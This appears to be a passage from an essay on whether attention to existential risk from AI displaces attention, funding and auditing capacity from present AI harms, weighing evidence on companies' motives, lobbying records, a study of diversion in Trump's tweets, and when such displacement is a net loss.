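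Thresholds for harm can exclude present harms in the same way. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not use the bill to block a model for wrongly denying benefits to 100,000 people. After criticism from AI safety advocates, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds, as Lau and colleagues report.

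A federal law can also cancel (preempt) state laws. If Congress created strong audits for catastrophic risk and in return cancelled state laws on automated discrimination, people would lose protection from present harms even if legislators had spent just as much time on those harms. The effect depends on the wording. The June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, which might leave in place laws on how employers use AI. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the Frontier Act's sponsors, has since been working on a version that would cancel only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues.

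Even a law without thresholds or preemption needs people to carry it out. If there are only 50 qualified auditors and a new law requires 40 of them to test models for dangerous capabilities, 10 remain to audit hiring tools, credit scores and everything else. Regulators could make this displacement easy to measure by requiring auditors to report their hours for each type of risk.

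## Judging motive and loss

Even if article counts, grant lists or auditors' timesheets showed that existential risk had drawn coverage, funding or time away from present harms, critics and defenders could still disagree about whether anyone intended this and whether it was a loss. The answers don't change the displacement coefficient. If a newspaper drops a story about a biased benefits system, readers don't get the story whether an executive plotted to keep it out or an editor found extinction more interesting.

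### Four possibilities

Motive and effect can combine in four ways:

| | Present harms lose nothing | Present harms lose out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere warning | The warning does no damage | The damage is a side effect |
| Warning meant to divert | The plan fails | The plan works |

Deliberate diversion means promoting existential risk in order to draw a resource away from present harms, which differs from insincerity. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three motives that cynics attribute to AI companies: making their products sound powerful, distracting people from nearer harms, and getting rules that shut out smaller rivals. An executive who exaggerated the danger to impress investors would be insincere without trying to divert anyone. An executive could also truly fear extinction and still bring it up to avoid questions about data centres.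 In a mixed case, it helps to ask whether the executive would have given the same warning at the same time without bad news to escape.

People who suspect diversion usually point out that AI companies benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, data centres or the military use of AI. She may well be right, but people often benefit from things they didn't plan. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has argued that a rule's benefit to an industry doesn't by itself show that the industry captured the regulator. If benefit proved intent, critics who compete with safety researchers for grants would also be suspect, because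 they would gain if funders lost interest in extinction risk.

### Weighing the clues

Better evidence of intent could come from internal documents, from timing, and from lobbying records that show a company fighting rules on present harms while promoting talk of existential risk. The value of a clue depends on how much more likely it is if the warning was meant to divert than if it wasn't:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if meant to divert / chance of the clue otherwise)

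Here are some invented figures:

| Clue | Chance if meant to divert | Chance otherwise | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The warning comes in a week of bad news about present harms | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |
| The company lobbies against a rule on present harms | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Investigators find a memo proposing the warning as a way to bury bad news | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Investigators find no such memo | 80% | 99.9% | 0.8 |

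Someone who initially gives diversion a 10 per cent chance of being the motive (odds of 1 to 9) should raise that to about 12 per cent on learning of the timing. The timing is a weak clue because AI companies get bad press in most weeks, so most sincere warnings would also coincide with bad press. Adding the lobbying raises the figure to about 17 per cent. That is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, but a company is most likely to be fighting a bill on present harms when those harms are in the news. The memo alone would raise the chance from 10 per cent to about 96 per cent.

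Finding no memo means little if nobody has been able to search properly. That may change, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have promised investigations of AI companies. If investigators with subpoenas had a 60 per cent chance of finding proof of a diversion plan that existed, finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 and would cut a 10 per cent probability that there was a plan to about 4 per cent.

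These clues are all about motive, so they help to choose a row in the first table, but choosing a column requires an estimate of displacement.

### Trump's tweets and the Mueller investigation

A study of Donald Trump's first two years as president tested for both a motive and an effect. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president’s tweets to understand political diversion*, asked whether he used Twitter to draw the press away from Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. They looked for two links:

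1. When the *New York Times* and ABC's evening news covered Russia or Mueller more, did Trump tweet more about his preferred subjects that day?
2. When he did, was there less coverage of Russia or Mueller the next day?

They chose "China", "jobs" and "immigration" as markers of his preferred subjects, and controlled for long-term trends, differences between weeks, and earlier values of each series.

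Lewandowsky and colleagues found both links. Each extra ABC headline about Russia or Mueller was associated with about 0.2 extra mentions of the three words in that day's tweets. Each extra mention was associated with about 0.4 fewer occurrences of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's *Times*. The evidence for the second link is weaker. That link just missed statistical significance for each outlet separately and reached it when they averaged the two. When they estimated both links together and used each day's tweets to predict the next day's coverage, none of the three estimates was significant at the 5 per cent level.

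Even if both links are causal, Trump's response to bad news reduced coverage very little. For ABC, a hundred extra headlines would have led to about 21 extra mentions in his tweets, which would have reduced the next day's headlines by about 0.8.

The study also used placebo topics, which posed no threat to Trump. Neither link was statistically significant for coverage of Brexit. This offers limited reassurance, because the estimate for the first link was larger for Brexit than for the *Times*'s coverage of Russia and Mueller, though much less precise. In a broader and more convincing test, Lewandowsky and colleagues checked pairs of words from all of Trump's tweets against coverage of skiing, football, gardening, vegetarianism and the economy. Only 2 of 7,425 tests showed both links, about a fortieth of the rate for Russia and Mueller.

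They say they cannot infer intent from these data, since Trump may have been acting on intuition. Something else may also have influenced both his tweets and the news.

A researcher could adapt the design to AI by first testing whether a company's senior staff talk more about extinction on days when the press blames the company for a present harm, such as a chatbot's part in a suicide. The researcher would then test whether coverage of that harm falls afterwards. Rival companies' staff would make a good comparison group, because they face the same general news about AI but not the same scandal. The study should leave out incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which give people a sincere reason to warn about AI as well as giving the company a reason to change the subject. The main difficulty is getting enough data. Trump tweeted nearly every day, whereas a chief executive may mention extinction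 a few times a month, so the study would need several years of statements from many people.

### Were the 2026 warnings sincere?

Lennard found the timing of the warnings suspicious, but a coincidence with bad news deserves a low ratio, for the reason given above. Jacob Coxon's resignation four days before the executives spoke may also explain the timing. But she thinks speculating about what the executives believe is a waste of time, and argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them in any case. That claim is about benefit and effect, so it could be true even of a completely sincere warning.

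Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argues that the warnings hurt the companies by leading politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the companies needed to grow quickly and prepare to sell shares to the public. If this was marketing, he says, it was "a massive failure". His argument is evidence against a competent plan to divert attention, though companies sometimes misjudge how the public will react. As for the warnings' effect, if fear of extinction led politicians to try to stop data centres, it helped people who oppose them because of their use of power and water. Kantrowitz adds that whistleblowers can gain book deals and jobs from speaking out, so a warning can benefit the person who gives it even when it costs the company money.

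Company leaders' earlier behaviour is more informative than the timing. Alexander notes that Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it is very unlikely that he invented his concern to escape bad press in 2026. Many researchers with no stake in the companies share the fear. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Some companies may still have amplified a real concern when it suited them, so Alexander goes too far in calling all the cynical explanations "clearly false".

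One of his examples shows how motives can differ within a company. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy adviser at OpenAI, gave executives a presentation on how AI laboratories might cooperate to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

*AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that in April, a few months before the warnings, AI firms were trying to persuade the public that AI was not an existential threat. That is hard to reconcile with a long-running plan to use extinction as a distraction, although a company could have changed its approach by September.

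Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, complain that few people have considered a third view, that the warnings are sincere but wrong and make AI less safe. They don't think the warnings were coordinated. In their account, the summer's hacking incidents had left people in the safety community anxious and eager to speak to the press, and Coxon's resignation gave them the opportunity. They also say the resignation got far more media attention than the hacks. If so, editors find extinction more newsworthy than hacking, but this doesn't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of hacking, because the hacks came first.

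Another possibility is that the companies want to shape regulation. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours regulation, argues in the institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash* that companies can no longer oppose every rule, so each is trying to put itself "in the driver's seat". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a related strategy, in which companies use technical work on privacy, fairness and alignment to gain legal influence. Neither strategy requires drawing attention away from present harms, and the second uses work on those harms.

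This evidence only weakly supports the claim that the warnings were a deliberate diversion. Most of the people who gave them probably believed what they said, and some of their employers probably also saw an opportunity.

### What lobbying records show

Lobbying records show how many people lobby on AI and who hires them. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, searched American federal disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring. But a keyword search counts a lobbyist who supports an audit law the same as one who opposes it, so the study can't show what the companies wanted.

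The disclosures have the same limitation. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists what Anthropic and OpenAI discussed with officials from July to September 2026. Anthropic's subjects included child safety online, export controls and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests and safety oversight for its most advanced models. Anthropic was therefore lobbying on at least two present harms in the quarter when it warned about extinction. But as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, listing a subject doesn't reveal whether a company supports or opposes a measure.

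Other sources do reveal some positions. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Google backed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and Anthropic opposed it. States regulate both kinds of risk, so Anthropic's position isn't what deliberate diversion would predict. OpenAI's position fits better, but it also fits a general dislike of regulation. The same is true of some election spending. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that a political fund that got much of its money from Brockman has opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored an AI safety bill. If a company wanted people to talk about extinction without passing laws about it, its opposition to safety bills would look much the same as that of a company with no such plan.

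Formal comments on proposed rules would be better data, because companies have to argue for a position in them. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. They found little sign that businesses were using comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. A researcher could use the same comments to record whether each company supports or opposes measures on each concern. If companies that warn about extinction oppose rules on present harms no more than other AI companies do, that would count against deliberate diversion.

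### When displacement is a loss

Counting articles or dollars cannot establish whether displacement is also distraction, because that depends on whether the attention or money would have done more good if spent on reducing present harms.

Suppose the displacement coefficient is −0.3, so that ten extra units for existential risk cost present harms three. The rise did more harm than good only if those three units were worth more than the ten, which means that a unit for present harms must be worth more than 3.3 times a unit for existential risk. In general, the ratio has to exceed 1 divided by the size of the coefficient:

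| Displacement coefficient | A unit for present harms must be worth more than |
| --- | --- |
| −0.05 | 20 units for existential risk |
| −0.1 | 10 |
| −0.3 | 3.3 |
| −1 | 1 |

This leaves out where the other seven units came from. If they were new money that a donor would otherwise have kept, ignoring them may be reasonable. If they came from work on malaria, they belong in the calculation. Suppose a unit is worth 1 when spent on existential risk and 0.5 when spent on malaria. The rise then adds 10 in value but takes away 3.5 from malaria work, so a unit spent on present harms only has to be worth more than about 2.2 for the rise to be a net loss.

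A rise can also be worthwhile overall and still involve distraction. If a unit for present harms is worth twice a unit for existential risk, the ten units gained for existential risk outweigh the three lost from present harms by 10 to 6. But those three would have done more good if they had stayed with present harms, and it would have been better to find all ten elsewhere. A defender who says the campaign was worth it and a critic who says it distracted from present harms could both be right.

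People can agree about the coefficient and still disagree about whether there was a net loss. Suppose two readers both accept that $10 million for existential risk took $3 million from work on present harms, and that each $1 million spent on present harms does as much good as saving 20 lives. The first reader believes that $1 million spent on existential risk lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 80 lives on average, so the $10 million gained 800 lives and lost 60. The second reader thinks the reduction is a thousand times smaller, which means the $10 million gained less than one life and lost 60.

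Better data on displacement wouldn't change either reader's mind. The first would approve of the rise even if the coefficient were −1, and the second would object even if it were −0.01. But someone who valued one unit for present harms as much as five units for existential risk would approve at −0.1 and object at −0.3.

### Is the argument about distraction worth having?

Grunewald gathered much of the early evidence and concluded that the argument about distraction wasn't important. Grunewald thinks the real dispute is about how big the risks are. If people agreed about that, they would stop arguing about distraction, but without that agreement they may never settle the argument. On this view, if extinction from AI turned out to be extremely unlikely, it should get no attention in policy debates, even if it took little attention from other concerns.

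This is right about people with views as far apart as the two readers above. It is less convincing for everyone else, because the size of a risk doesn't determine what an extra dollar achieves. Someone could think extinction is a much greater danger than present harms and still prefer to give the next dollar to present harms, perhaps because the best safety projects already have all the money they can use.

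Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that existential risk deserves attention even if it is unlikely, because the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a limit of roughly 1 in 10 million, based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation. Even at that level, the expected toll would be 800 lives.

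He therefore thinks the burden of proof should be heavier for people who want to set the risk aside, who have to be extremely sure of themselves, than for people who want it taken seriously. He also objects to attacks on the motives of those who give warnings. He expects such attacks whenever a warning is inconvenient, and thinks decision-makers should ignore them unless they bear on the warning's credibility.

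One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Many critics reject those probabilities, so the disagreement is again about the size of the risk.

Even if Price is right, his principle shows only that existential risk should get some attention. It doesn't show how much, or whether additional attention should be taken from present harms. Price wants people to work on both concerns together.

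Displacement is worth measuring even while people disagree about the risks, because those who lose by it need to know. An organisation that helps people wrongly denied benefits by software can look for other donors if it learns that its main funder is moving to existential risk. A legislature that discovers it has neglected biased hiring tools can schedule another hearing. The measurement is also useful to people who think the rise in existential-risk work was worth it. If present harms lose three units when existential risk gains ten, a funder who values both can budget for 13 units and replace the loss.
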